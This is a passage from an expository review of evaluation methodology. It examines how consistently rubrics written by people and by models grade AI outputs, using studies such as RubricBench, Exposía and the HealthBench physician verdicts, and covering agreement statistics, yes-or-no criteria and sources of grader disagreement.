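| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Agreement between rankings of four patches (Kendall's tau) | 0.960 | 0.732 to 0.750 |
| Tasks on which all four patches kept their order | 63 of 100 | 33 to 37 of 100 |

Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric. Little of the 0.081 variation between rubrics can come from the judge's inconsistency, because the researchers averaged five gradings before comparing rubrics. Two rubrics with the same number of criteria and the same balance of categories can therefore give noticeably different scores. Across all 1,451 patches that AI systems submitted for these tasks, changing the rubric moved a patch's score by about 0.11 on average.

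Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.96 means about 98% of pairs keep their order, and 0.74 means about 87% do. These patches should have been easy to rank, because the researchers had picked the lowest, middle and highest scorers on each task and added the project's own fix. When they ranked all the submitted patches, tau between rubrics was only 0.67 to 0.68. The last row of the table also understates the difference, because a task had to keep the same order through all five gradings to count among the 63, but only between two rubrics to count among the 33 to 37.

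Results that combine many tasks were much steadier. Gerek and colleagues calculated how often a patch that passed a project's tests scored higher than one that failed them. Over the 77 tasks that had both kinds of patch, the averages for the three sets of rubrics were 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818. The figures for individual tasks varied more, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.74 between sets. The choice of rubric therefore matters less for comparing AI systems over a whole benchmark than for judging whether one particular patch is good.

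Averaging several rubrics by the same author can't remove a preference they all share. In the main test, which used one rubric per task, correct patches that resembled the project's own fix averaged 0.872, while correct patches written differently averaged 0.777. The gap was widest on criteria about which files and functions to change. Some of these criteria probably describe one particular solution rather than what any solution must do. A second rubric from the same model would probably favour the same kind of patch.

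All three rubrics came from one model with one prompt, so the 0.081 resembles one person's occasion noise and doesn't measure how far two experts would differ. Other models show the same instability. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 test environments, and in 27 of them the rubrics led to conflicting verdicts. The benchmark's overall rate for Opus was 7.7 points lower when averaged over repeated rubrics than when based on one rubric per environment.

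*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of different rubric authors. In one condition, each model judge wrote its own rubric and graded with it. The mean correlation between scores was only 0.224 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.254 for Qwen3-235B. Agreement increased most when every judge built its rubric around the same five dimensions. When Claude wrote the whole rubric for every judge, the correlation rose by another 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1 but fell by 0.05 for Qwen3-235B.

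This suggests that whoever chooses the headings settles much of the standard before anyone writes a criterion. The coding agent in the Gerek study always worked under the same four headings, which may be one reason why scores from its different rubrics still correlated at about 0.87. The two studies used different tasks, though, so we can't be sure that the headings explain the whole gap.

### Three people and ten business questions

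*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with human rubric authors. The paper's benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions based on business school cases. A model turns the instructor's written solution into a checklist of equally weighted criteria, and a model judge applies it. The experiment tested whether people would grade similarly.

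Three annotators trained in grading business cases worked through the same ten assignments. For each assignment, the annotator read the case, the question and the instructor's solution, wrote at least three criteria, and then saw the AI's answer and graded it with those criteria. The annotator saw the automated rubric and its score last, so neither could influence what the annotator wrote.

The annotators wrote an average of 10.7 criteria per question, and two people's lists for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. Ten assignments with three annotators each gave 30 pairs of scores, and in 14 of these pairs (46.7%) the two scores were within ten percentage points of each other. The automated score was that close to an annotator's score 40% of the time, only slightly less often than two annotators' scores were to each other.

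In one case, the same answer met none of the criteria on one annotator's list and all of those on another's, so its scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Each list had at least three criteria, so a single careless verdict can't explain the gap. Either the two annotators asked for quite different things or they read the answer in opposite ways.

Patel and colleagues report wider gaps where annotators' rubrics differed in level of detail or where the annotators themselves had different thresholds for giving partial credit. Each annotator graded only with their own rubric, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of the graders. The 46.7% figure therefore reflects both, and annotators might have agreed more closely if only their rubrics had differed.

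The instructor's solution probably made the three annotators' criteria more alike, since all of them could draw on it. Experts without a shared model answer, such as the HealthBench physicians, would have less reason to choose the same criteria. With only ten questions, a few unusual cases could also have shifted the result considerably.

In a better design, several experts would each write a rubric for the same task, then grade with their own and one another's. Beckman, Burke and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks*, did part of this. Two pairs of undergraduates each wrote a rubric and later graded with the other pair's. But the pairs wrote rubrics for different exam questions, so no question had two student rubrics to compare.

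### Why accepting a criterion is a weaker test

After grading, the BusinessCaseBench annotators rated the automated rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable every time. They also compared each automated rubric with their own, and in 96% of cases rated the two either strongly aligned or "divergent but valid". The published figure combines these two ratings, so it doesn't show how often the rubrics diverged. The annotators had written different rubrics from one another and often reached different scores, but they had almost no objection to the automated rubrics.

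*PRBench*, a set of expert rubrics for law and finance, relies on experts approving criteria that others wrote. An expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question, and a second expert reviewed and edited them. Later, an expert who hadn't written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", based on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and gave a short reason. These experts agreed with the criteria 93.9% of the time.

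The figure is good evidence that the rubrics contain few mistaken or eccentric demands, but much weaker evidence that another expert would have written the same rubric. An expert can approve a criterion just by finding nothing wrong with it, but to choose it unprompted they have to think of it and consider it worth including ahead of other things. In the chest pain example, D could approve all four of E's criteria, an agreement rate of 100%, although only two of them were on D's own list and the two rubrics gave scores of 0.75 and 0.25.

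The experts in *PRBench*'s check also judged whether the criteria were relevant, not how many points they should be worth. An expert might agree that a legal answer should mention a filing deadline but think this deserves 3 points instead of 9.

Researchers in educational testing have long asked both whether each item belongs in a test and whether the items together cover the subject. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, apply this distinction to AI rubrics. For the first question they use the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. A panel of N experts votes on whether a criterion is essential, and e of them say yes:

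content validity ratio = (e − N/2) / (N/2)

If four of five experts call a criterion essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.6. The ratio is 1 when every expert does and −1 when none do. A rubric's score is the average ratio across its criteria.

Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by human experts and damaged them in known ways. When they deleted half of the criteria, the average ratio held steady, because it covers only the criteria that remain, and those are as essential as before. Their panel consisted of five expert personas that a model had invented for each task, so the experiment doesn't show what real experts would think of these rubrics. But the same arithmetic applies to a human panel, and to any other check that goes through a finished list one criterion at a time.

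Measuring omissions therefore requires a second list. Gerek and colleagues did not have human reviewers check their criteria or experts list the requirements independently. They say that reviewers could check whether the existing criteria are legitimate, but that finding missing ones would take the experts' independent lists.

*RubricCraft* (2026) could check its rubrics against a second list, because its benchmark of spreadsheet tasks specifies the fixes each task needs. The method improves model-written rubrics by using the differences between attempts at a task. Given attempts from three model families, it revised 20 tasks' rubrics that it had accepted unchanged when given only one attempt. On the tasks it revised, the rubrics covered 38.5% of the required fixes before revision and still less than half (48.6%) afterwards.

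The benchmark's list isn't perfect either. The same process led to an audit of the reference answers for 19 tasks, and 11 were judged wrong. Comparing two lists can show that the rubrics differ, but someone still has to decide which one is right.

### How model-written rubrics differ from human ones

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written rubrics with human ones on 1,147 pairs of AI replies, each labelled with the reply people preferred. Two annotators each write a rubric independently, seeing only the user's instruction and not the replies. A senior reviewer then merges the two, keeping the agreed criteria and removing any that seem subjective, ambiguous or inessential. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

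The researchers had seven models pick the better reply in each pair. The models agreed with the human preference 47% to 60% of the time when they used rubrics they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time when they used the human rubrics. Agreement rose by at least 22 percentage points for every model.

To find out whether the rubrics or the graders were at fault, Zhang and colleagues also had two people judge a random 100 of the pairs:

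| Who applied the rubric | Accuracy with human rubrics | Accuracy with Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

On these pairs, who wrote the rubric mattered much more than who applied it. People scored 31 points lower with Gemini's rubrics than with the human ones, and Gemini scored 29 points lower. Gemini scored 9 points below people when both used the human rubrics and 7 points below when both used Gemini's. Guessing would score 50%.

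The differences are probably smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers deliberately kept difficult ones, including many in which the worse reply was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Without a rubric, some models did worse than guessing. The human rubrics also had an advantage, since people had supplied the preferences that counted as correct.

When Zhang and colleagues matched the criteria themselves, five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the human list. The researchers call these "hallucinations", which is too harsh for some of them. Under their matching rules, a criterion much broader than its human counterpart doesn't count as a match. The reviewer may also have dropped a criterion that only one of the two annotators included, and a model that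 listed it would then get no credit. Like HealthBench Professional's reviewed rubrics, the merged ones don't record such disagreements.

Combining more generated rubrics didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o mini was right 48.0% of the time with four generated rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% throughout. More human criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 75.4% with two human criteria to 85.3% with eight, and GPT-4o mini rose from 64.5% to 72.7%. Even two human criteria worked better than any number of generated rubrics. If the models' omissions were random, combining rubrics should have filled the gaps. In terms of the sampling view, the models were largely drawing requirements from a different set, rather than too few from the right one.

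The Gerek study adds a little evidence in the same direction. On 44 tasks from one project, it compared rubrics that averaged 10.4 criteria with rubrics that averaged 22.8. Both were equally good at separating patches that passed the tests from patches that failed, scoring about 0.75. More than doubling the number of criteria did not help by this measure, although the shorter rubrics may already have covered everything the model could come up with.

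Human and model standards differed most on safety. Accuracy on the safety pairs was 25% to 39% with generated rubrics and 89% to 95% with human rubrics. One instruction was to write explicit, fetishistic content about a real celebrity. The human rubric required a refusal, while the generated one listed details the reply should include, so it rewarded the reply that complied.

Other cases are more debatable. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the reply to ask for the missing rate. The generated rubric checked the calculation using an assumed rate. A reply that assumed 3% and calculated the answer failed the first rubric and passed the second. RubricBench counts the second result as an error, but some users would rather have a worked example with a stated assumption than a question.

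## Whether yes-or-no criteria make graders agree more

Supporters of detailed rubrics often claim that people agree more when they answer many narrow yes-or-no questions than when they give a few broad ratings. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review of studies in which people graded medical answers from language models, reports that graders sometimes read the same criterion differently or struggled to distinguish neighbouring points on a scale. It recommends breaking broad concepts into specific items.

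The claim combines two changes, splitting a broad question into narrower ones and reducing the answer scale to yes or no. Splitting should help when graders have different parts of an output in mind. Reducing the scale can help or hurt. Suppose physician A rates the plainness of a reply's wording 4 out of 5 and physician B rates it 3. They would both say yes if a yes required at least 3, but they would give opposite answers if it required at least 4. The effect on agreement depends on where the rubric author sets the threshold and how many replies fall close to it.

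### Google's Precise Boolean rubrics

Google researchers tested narrower questions and yes-or-no answers together on health questions about diabetes, cardiovascular disease and obesity. Metwally and McDuff (2025) explain in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* that the team started with Likert items, which are multi-point ratings, and rewrote them over several rounds as a much longer list of yes-or-no questions. In an invented example, "How well does the reply use the patient's health data?" might become separate questions about blood glucose, cholesterol and resting heart rate. The team called the result a Precise Boolean rubric.

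Medical experts, non-experts and a model judge graded the answers. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), was significantly higher with the yes-or-no questions than with the Likert items. But the full list took people too long, so the team added a filter that keeps only the questions relevant to each query and answer. The filtered list preserved the gain in agreement and took about half as long as the Likert ratings.

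This comparison can't show that the yes-or-no format raised agreement, because the new rubric also had many more questions. Adding questions can raise agreement by itself, since graders' errors partly cancel out in a total. Test designers estimate this effect with the Spearman–Brown formula, where r is the correlation between two graders on one question and k is the number of questions:

correlation between totals = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

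If two graders' answers to each question correlate at 0.3, their totals over ten questions correlate at 3 / 3.7, or 0.81, under the Spearman-Brown formula, even though they still often disagree on individual questions. The formula assumes that every question measures the same quality and that errors are independent, which is only roughly true of real criteria. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to collect both yes-or-no and multi-point answers to the same questions.

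The filter may also have removed some disagreement before the grading began. Three medical experts labelled which questions were relevant, and the majority decided. Suppose two of them think advice on weight loss needn't mention sleep, and the third thinks it should. With a broad rating, the third expert could mark down a reply that ignores sleep. But the vote removes the question about sleep, so the agreement figure no longer reflects the experts' different standards on it.

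The team then had Gemini, Google's language model, do the filtering. Its decisions matched the experts' majority view 77% of the time, and agreement among graders improved as much as it had with the experts' own filter. This is useful for anyone who wants to automate the process, but it is also a reason to be cautious about using agreement as a measure, because agreement improved just as much with a filter that was wrong nearly a quarter of the time by the experts' standard.

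Gemini also saw the answer when it chose the questions. If an answer never mentioned cholesterol, Gemini might remove a question about cholesterol as irrelevant, and the omission would not lower the score. There is some evidence against this effect being large. When the researchers added progressively more health data to the prompts, scores rose in much the same way with the full list of questions and the filtered lists.

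### Yes-or-no questions alongside graded scales

Studies that use both formats don't show a consistent advantage for yes-or-no questions. In *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education*, five people rated 300 chatbot answers about a diabetic eye disease. Their agreement was a kappa of 0.581 on a yes-or-no question about safety, and ICCs of 0.81 to 0.87 on multi-point scales such as accuracy and empathy. *Evaluating a Guideline-Integrated Clinical Interaction Framework Vs a Standard Large Language Model*, which concerns dietary advice for people with recurrent kidney stones, reports a kappa of 0.944 on a yes-or-no safety question. Kappas and ICCs aren't directly comparable, but the two safety questions had the same answer format and were scored with the same version of kappa, and agreement still differed greatly. The unsafe answers may have been more obvious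 in the kidney stone study.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar mismatch when they collected a second set of labels for 50 of their 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Of the six criteria, naturalness had the highest agreement, with a kappa of 0.870 on a four-point scale. Factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, had a kappa of 0.622. Disagreements about accuracy were typically over whether an omission counts as a factual gap. The kappa for naturalness is raised by partial credit for near misses, and one criterion can't represent all yes-or-no questions. But "is this reply accurate?" is still a broad question when graders can only answer yes or no.

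### Removing the criteria from an exam rubric

Lin had six model judges mark the same answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams. Their agreement (ICC) was 0.880 when they had the official answer and the detailed criteria, 0.888 with the official answer alone, and 0.628 with neither.

The criteria made a small difference that did not show up in the ICC. Without them, the average gap between the highest and lowest mark for an answer grew from 0.122 to 0.145 of full marks, and the judges gave slightly higher marks. Removing the official answer as well had much larger effects. Marks rose by 0.074, and even the official answers, submitted as if a student had written them, averaged only 0.957. Reasoning effort also began to matter. GPT-5.6 Luna's marks differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

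Lin warns that an ICC can also be low because answers get similar marks, which is why it was only 0.466 on the exam questions with no published marking criteria. The standard deviation of the answers' average marks was 0.043 on those questions and 0.22 to 0.28 on the others.

The same thing explains part of the fall to 0.628. Without the official answer, the typical question kept only 68% of its original spread in marks between answers. If the spread had shrunk by that much on every question and disagreement had stayed the same, the ICC would have become roughly

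0.68² × 0.88 / (0.68² × 0.88 + 0.12) = 0.77

The rest of the fall therefore probably reflects real disagreement. This estimate is rough because the 68% is a median over the five questions whose answers differed clearly in quality.

Most of the evidence that criteria are redundant also comes from those five questions. Three of the other seven were essays with no official answer, so removing their criteria left the judges with only the question and the essay. The essays' marks stayed within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance the judges had. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell good prose from bad, and Lin had no human markers to determine which.

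Lin's ablation isn't a direct test of yes-or-no criteria either, because ten of the twelve questions used criteria with more than two levels, and one criterion had 26. Lin left out the questions with a single two-level criterion. The judges agreed almost perfectly on those (ICC 0.983), but most were in subjects like mathematics and physics and had an official answer to check against.

### Tasks with no official answer

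Lin's result doesn't show that HealthBench could do without its criteria, because most long AI outputs have no official answer. A HealthBench criterion such as "urges emergency care" specifies what a good reply contains, as the official answer does in an exam. Removing the criteria from HealthBench would be closer to Lin's third condition, where the judges had neither criteria nor an official answer.

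Even in that condition, some questions lost more of their spread in marks than others. A mathematics question and a civics question kept all of it, because the judges could work out the answers themselves. Questions that the judges could check only against the official answer kept 30% to 36%. By analogy, a model judge probably doesn't need a criterion to recognize that chest pain may need emergency care, but without one it has no way to work out that a particular physician expects the reply to ask how long the pain has lasted.

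PaperBench fits this pattern. Its judge did best where it could compare an agent's output with findings in the paper, and worst on code, where it had no official version to compare with. But some of the difference may be because many of the results it graded were probably failures that were easy to spot.

An official answer doesn't guarantee agreement on open-ended work, though. The BusinessCaseBench annotators all had the instructor's solution and still often gave quite different scores. A solution to a business case includes many points, and annotators have to decide which ones an answer needs.

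### Thirty-six criteria and two instructors

Graders sometimes disagree even when they share both the criteria and written descriptions of each score. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) presents research proposals by computer science students, along with their grades. Two instructors independently graded each of 55 drafts on 36 criteria, of which 24 had two possible scores and 12 had three. Grading one draft took an hour or two.

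The instructors' quadratic weighted agreement averaged 0.79, and their Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.20. Weighted agreement is 1 for identical scores and lower for scores that are further apart. A one-step difference gives 0.75 on a three-level criterion but 0 on a yes-or-no criterion, where the measure is the same as percent agreement.

The choice between these measures decides which type of criterion looks better. Averaging Zyska and colleagues' figures by type gives:

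| Type of criterion | Number | Weighted agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 24 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Three levels | 12 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

The three-level criteria have higher weighted agreement than the yes-or-no criteria mainly because this measure gives partial credit for near misses. For example, on the criterion for how well a proposal sets out its problem, weighted agreement was 0.85 but alpha was zero. Most of the differences were of one step. If all of them were, the two instructors gave different scores to about 60% of the drafts (0.15 total credit lost / 0.25 lost per one-step difference).

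Alpha, like kappa, is erratic when nearly every draft gets the same score. The criteria on using the official template and on keeping to the page limit had weighted agreements of 0.96 and 0.98, but alphas of −0.01 and 0.66. These alphas depended on a few zeros. The template criterion had two zeros among its 110 scores, on different drafts, and the page-limit criterion had three, two of them on the same draft. Kappa had a similar problem in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, where raters gave identical scores to 98.2% of 110 medical answers on two clinical rubrics, but weighted kappa was only 0.491. Its 95% interval ran from −0.019 to 1.000, which included both chance and perfect agreement.

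The measures tell a more consistent story about criteria on which scores were evenly split. Here are six of the yes-or-no criteria:

| Criterion | Drafts scored "yes" | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a schedule | 96% | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Separates the student's contribution from earlier work | 70% | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Explains why the problem matters | 83% | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| Limits the question to what a bachelor's thesis can answer | 54% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
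| Discusses likely difficulties with the method | 56% | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Explains the method in detail | 47% | 0.49 | −0.01 |

On the last criterion, the instructors agreed no more often than they would have by chance. A "yes" required the proposal to explain its method comprehensively and precisely, but each instructor had to decide how much detail was enough. All seven criteria in the methodology group had only two levels, and this group had the lowest weighted agreement, 0.62.

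Some of the disagreement came from different instructions. The instructors who graded during the semester had to give students the benefit of the doubt, because the grades counted. The instructors who regraded the drafts later had no such rule, and most were more senior. The semester scores were on average 0.16 points higher per criterion. A rule about how to treat doubt is part of the grading standard, but none of the 36 criteria included it.

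Giving graders the same instructions wouldn't necessarily make them agree more. The instructors also graded students' reviews of one another's proposals, using 24 criteria. When two instructors from the later group graded the same review, alpha was 0.13, the same as between the two groups.

Zyska and colleagues don't compare the criteria with independent overall marks, so the low alphas don't show that itemizing made agreement worse. The separate scores did make it easy to trace some disagreements to problems that an overall mark would have hidden. Every draft had the required metadata, for instance, and all the disagreements about it came from one instructor who had misapplied the check. Instructors also disagreed about whether very short lists of methods counted as a methodology, which showed the team that the criterion's wording didn't distinguish between having a methodology and having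 an adequate one.

### Where two model judges disagree

Model judges also disagree on some kinds of criteria more than others. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply ResearcherBench's yes-or-no criteria to reports from three AI research systems. The judges disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, or 21.5%. The researchers then grouped the criteria by keyword, and one criterion could belong to several groups.

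| Type of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

Critical analysis, which includes assessing strengths and limitations, is the only type of criterion with both a large sample and clearly above-average disagreement. The instructors had similar trouble with methodology. Quantitative criteria had the most disagreement and criteria about depth the least, so judges don't simply agree on facts and disagree on opinions. However, the samples for those two types are small, and keywords are a crude guide to what a criterion requires.

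In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked a criterion as met and Claude marked it as unmet. If both judges had been equally strict and made random mistakes, the split would have been close to even. Splitting the task into 14 or so yes-or-no questions therefore did not remove the difference in overall strictness. Gemini's scores were higher for all three systems, by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges ranked the three systems in the same order on only 15 of the 65 research questions.

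### Whether agreement comes from asking easier questions

A rubric author can always raise agreement by replacing hard questions with easy ones. Graders agree much more on "Does the proposal include a schedule?" than on "Does it explain the method in detail?", but a supervisor probably cares more about the method. Deleting all seven methodology criteria from the Exposía rubric would raise average weighted agreement from 0.79 to 0.83, but it would make the rubric worse.

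Average alpha would stay at 0.20 after the same deletion. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so it gives less credit for questions that almost every draft passes, which partly protects against this kind of padding. The correction is unreliable for a single criterion, as the erratic alphas for the template and page limit show.

Important criteria can be easy to judge. ResearcherBench weights each criterion from 1, for details that are nice to have, to 3, for core findings. The two model judges agreed on 74% of verdicts for the least important criteria and 81% for each of the other two groups, so removing the core criteria would have slightly reduced overall agreement.

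Google's team gave a better reply by testing whether its yes-or-no questions could detect worse answers. The researchers had a language model answer health questions twice for each of 141 real people with conditions such as diabetes and high cholesterol. One prompt contained all the person's health data. The other left out the measurements most relevant to the condition and told the model not to use personal health data. A model judge then scored both answers. With the Precise Boolean rubric, the answers based on full data consistently scored much higher, which would not have happened if the questions were trivial. With the Likert ratings, the difference was smaller and inconsistent.

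The test covers only missing measurements, which probably favours the yes-or-no questions because a question about a specific measurement can catch its absence directly. It doesn't show that the questions would catch a frightening tone or poor clinical judgment. The researchers also used the full list of questions here, not the filtered list that made the method practical for human graders. Metwally and McDuff themselves accept that the nuance of a Likert scale is sometimes useful.

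Other rubric authors could run similar tests with faults that experts consider serious, such as a missing warning or a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. Agreement figures can't replace these tests, because judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with human experts, as happened with Han and Kim's judges.

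## Whether remaining disagreement is noise or a different standard

Graders who share a rubric still disagree, and a count of their conflicting verdicts doesn't show why. Suppose physicians A and B judge the same 100 borderline replies on "uses plain words" and give different verdicts on 50 of them. Both may be undecided about every reply and choosing practically at random. Or A may accept all 100, while B rejects the 50 that contain a medical term.

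Regrading would separate these possibilities. If the physicians judged the same replies again some months later, the undecided ones would each contradict about 50 of their own earlier verdicts, while the ones with firm views would contradict none. For yes-or-no verdicts the relationship is exact. Let a be the probability that A would say "met" for a given reply on any given day, and b the same for B. Averaged over all the replies,

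disagreement between A and B − average disagreement with oneself = average of (a − b)²

For the undecided physicians, the difference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For the firm physicians, it is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because a and b differ by 1 on half of the replies. The formula assumes that graders don't remember their first verdicts, so researchers need to leave a long gap between the two rounds.

If nobody has graded anything twice, researchers can look for patterns across cases. If B rejects medical terms in reply after reply, that is unlikely to be a series of slips. They can also test whether B's past verdicts predict B's verdict on a new reply, since random slips can't be predicted. But with either method, researchers can mistake overall leniency or harshness for a specific standard, because a grader who fails almost everything is also consistent and easy to predict.

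### What 60,896 HealthBench verdicts show

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for such patterns in the 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians that OpenAI had used to check HealthBench's judge. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each a single reply judged on one consensus criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these cases.

Their main model treats each verdict (1 or 0) as a sum:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + residual

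The residual is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The variance divides up like this:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square root of 0.0043 is 0.066, so a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average says "met" only about 7 percentage points more often. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of split cases fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

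The residual that Borgohain and Mariathas equate with pattern noise plus occasion noise also includes differences between replies, because their model has no term for the reply. If one reply urges emergency care and another doesn't, the two get different verdicts on that criterion, and this difference goes into the residual even if every physician agrees about both replies.

The variance between two physicians' verdicts is 0.5 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so the average is about 0.11. The residual variance is 0.148, so by this rough calculation at least 0.035 of it, or nearly a quarter, reflects differences between replies on which the physicians agreed.

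Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled the splits directly and found that the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians split, depending on the method. A share of 3.9%, one of their estimates, still means that split rates differ between criteria with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. When criteria were grouped by topic, the split rate ranged from 19.2% for those about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for those about asking for more context.

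Most other explanations accounted for little of the disagreement. None of the 300 pairwise comparisons between medical specialties showed a reliable difference in split rates. Physicians were no more likely to agree when grading within their own specialty, although Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they graded. Criteria that call for a value judgment produced more splits than factual ones, but the criterion's wording and length and the reply's length together explained only about 1% of the variation. A model that used the full text of the conversation, reply and criterion predicted splits no better than chance.

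Physicians agreed more about clearly good and clearly bad replies than about mediocre ones. Part of this pattern arises because quality and agreement were measured from the same verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each case out of its own quality score, quality explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The clearest predictor was missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty. Some conversations lacked information or were ambiguous, so a follow-up question could help. In others, the only uncertainty was medical, meaning the evidence doesn't settle the answer.

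Borgohain and Mariathas compared the groups using odds ratios. The odds of a split are the probability that physicians split divided by the probability that they don't. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 0.152 | 1 (reference) |
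| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 0.155 | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 0.389 | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

A second set of labels supported the same conclusion. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the conversation gave too little context and 25.8% of cases where it gave enough.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling these gaps could reduce disagreement. It probably could, but the disagreement may not have been noise. Suppose the man with chest pain doesn't give his age. Two physicians might judge the same reply differently because one pictures a 25-year-old and the other a 70-year-old. Stating his age would resolve that difference. But they might also disagree about what a reply should do when the age is missing. One may want it to ask first, and the other may want advice that is safe at any age. Adding the age would remove this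 disagreement from the data, but the physicians would still have different standards.

The high rate of disagreement on criteria about asking for context fits this second explanation. The comparison also doesn't control for which criterion is being graded, so conversations with missing information may simply involve more of the criteria physicians disagree on.

The result for medical uncertainty is narrow because a criterion about expressing uncertainty only tests whether physicians agree that a reply should admit when the evidence doesn't settle a question. Physicians can agree on that and still disagree about which treatment they would choose. The interval is also consistent with a modest effect, up to a split rate of about 16%.

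Missing information explains little of the overall disagreement. The three categories together account for only 3.4% of the variation in splits, because physicians agree on most cases with missing information and disagree on many without it.

### Different standards behind similar leniency

A physician share of 2.4% shows that HealthBench's physicians have similar averages, but they may still apply different standards. In this invented example, two physicians grade comparable replies on two criteria.

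| Criterion | A says "met" | B says "met" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses plain words | 60% | 90% |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | 90% | 60% |
| Both together | 75% | 75% |

A and B are equally lenient overall, and the two criteria are equally easy on average. A model with terms only for physician and criterion would therefore assign zero variance to both and leave all of it in the residual. Detecting the difference between A and B requires a physician-by-criterion term, which measures how far each physician departs from their usual leniency on each criterion. Every departure is 15 percentage points, so the term's variance is 0.15² = 0.0225. That is 12% of the total variance of 0.1875, a fairly small share given that the physicians differ by 30 points on every criterion.

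Borgohain and Mariathas tried such a term and report the result in one sentence among their limitations. It took over half of the criterion's share and left the residual unchanged. Half of 15.8% is about 8%, more than three times the share for general leniency. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so a physician of average leniency would typically be that much stricter or more lenient than expected on a particular criterion.

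This is the best sign of divergent standards in the HealthBench data. Leniency and the physician-by-criterion term together have a variance of about 0.019, roughly a sixth of the 0.11 variance between physicians judging the same case. The estimate is crude because Borgohain and Mariathas give no exact figure or interval for the physician-by-criterion term. Physicians also graded different replies, so one who happened to get weak replies on a criterion could look strict on it. If the verdicts were spread evenly, each physician would have given only about ten per criterion.

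The other five-sixths of the disagreement depends on the particular reply. Some of it must be slips, but some could come from standards too specific for this analysis to detect. For example, B might accept "angina" when the reply explains it but reject "ischaemia" even with an explanation. If the rubric has only one criterion for plain words, a physician-by-criterion term can't represent that rule.

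The small number of graders is another limitation. Because 94.1% of cases have exactly two, most splits are one against one, and nobody can tell which physician holds the unusual view. With ten graders, we could at least distinguish a nine-to-one split from a five-to-five split. But a five-to-five split could still come from ten undecided physicians or from two groups with firm and opposite views.

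### A single omission in a bar exam

A small study of the Thai bar exam shows how a narrow difference in standards can look like general strictness. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners independently marked the same 15 essay answers out of 10, each with the official grading regulation and a model answer.

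Three of the 15 answers reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that the model answer treats as decisive. The regulation gives 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning. It doesn't specify which range applies when that section isn't cited.

| Average mark | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers without the citation | 1.3 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
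| Other 12 answers | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| All 15 answers | 4.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

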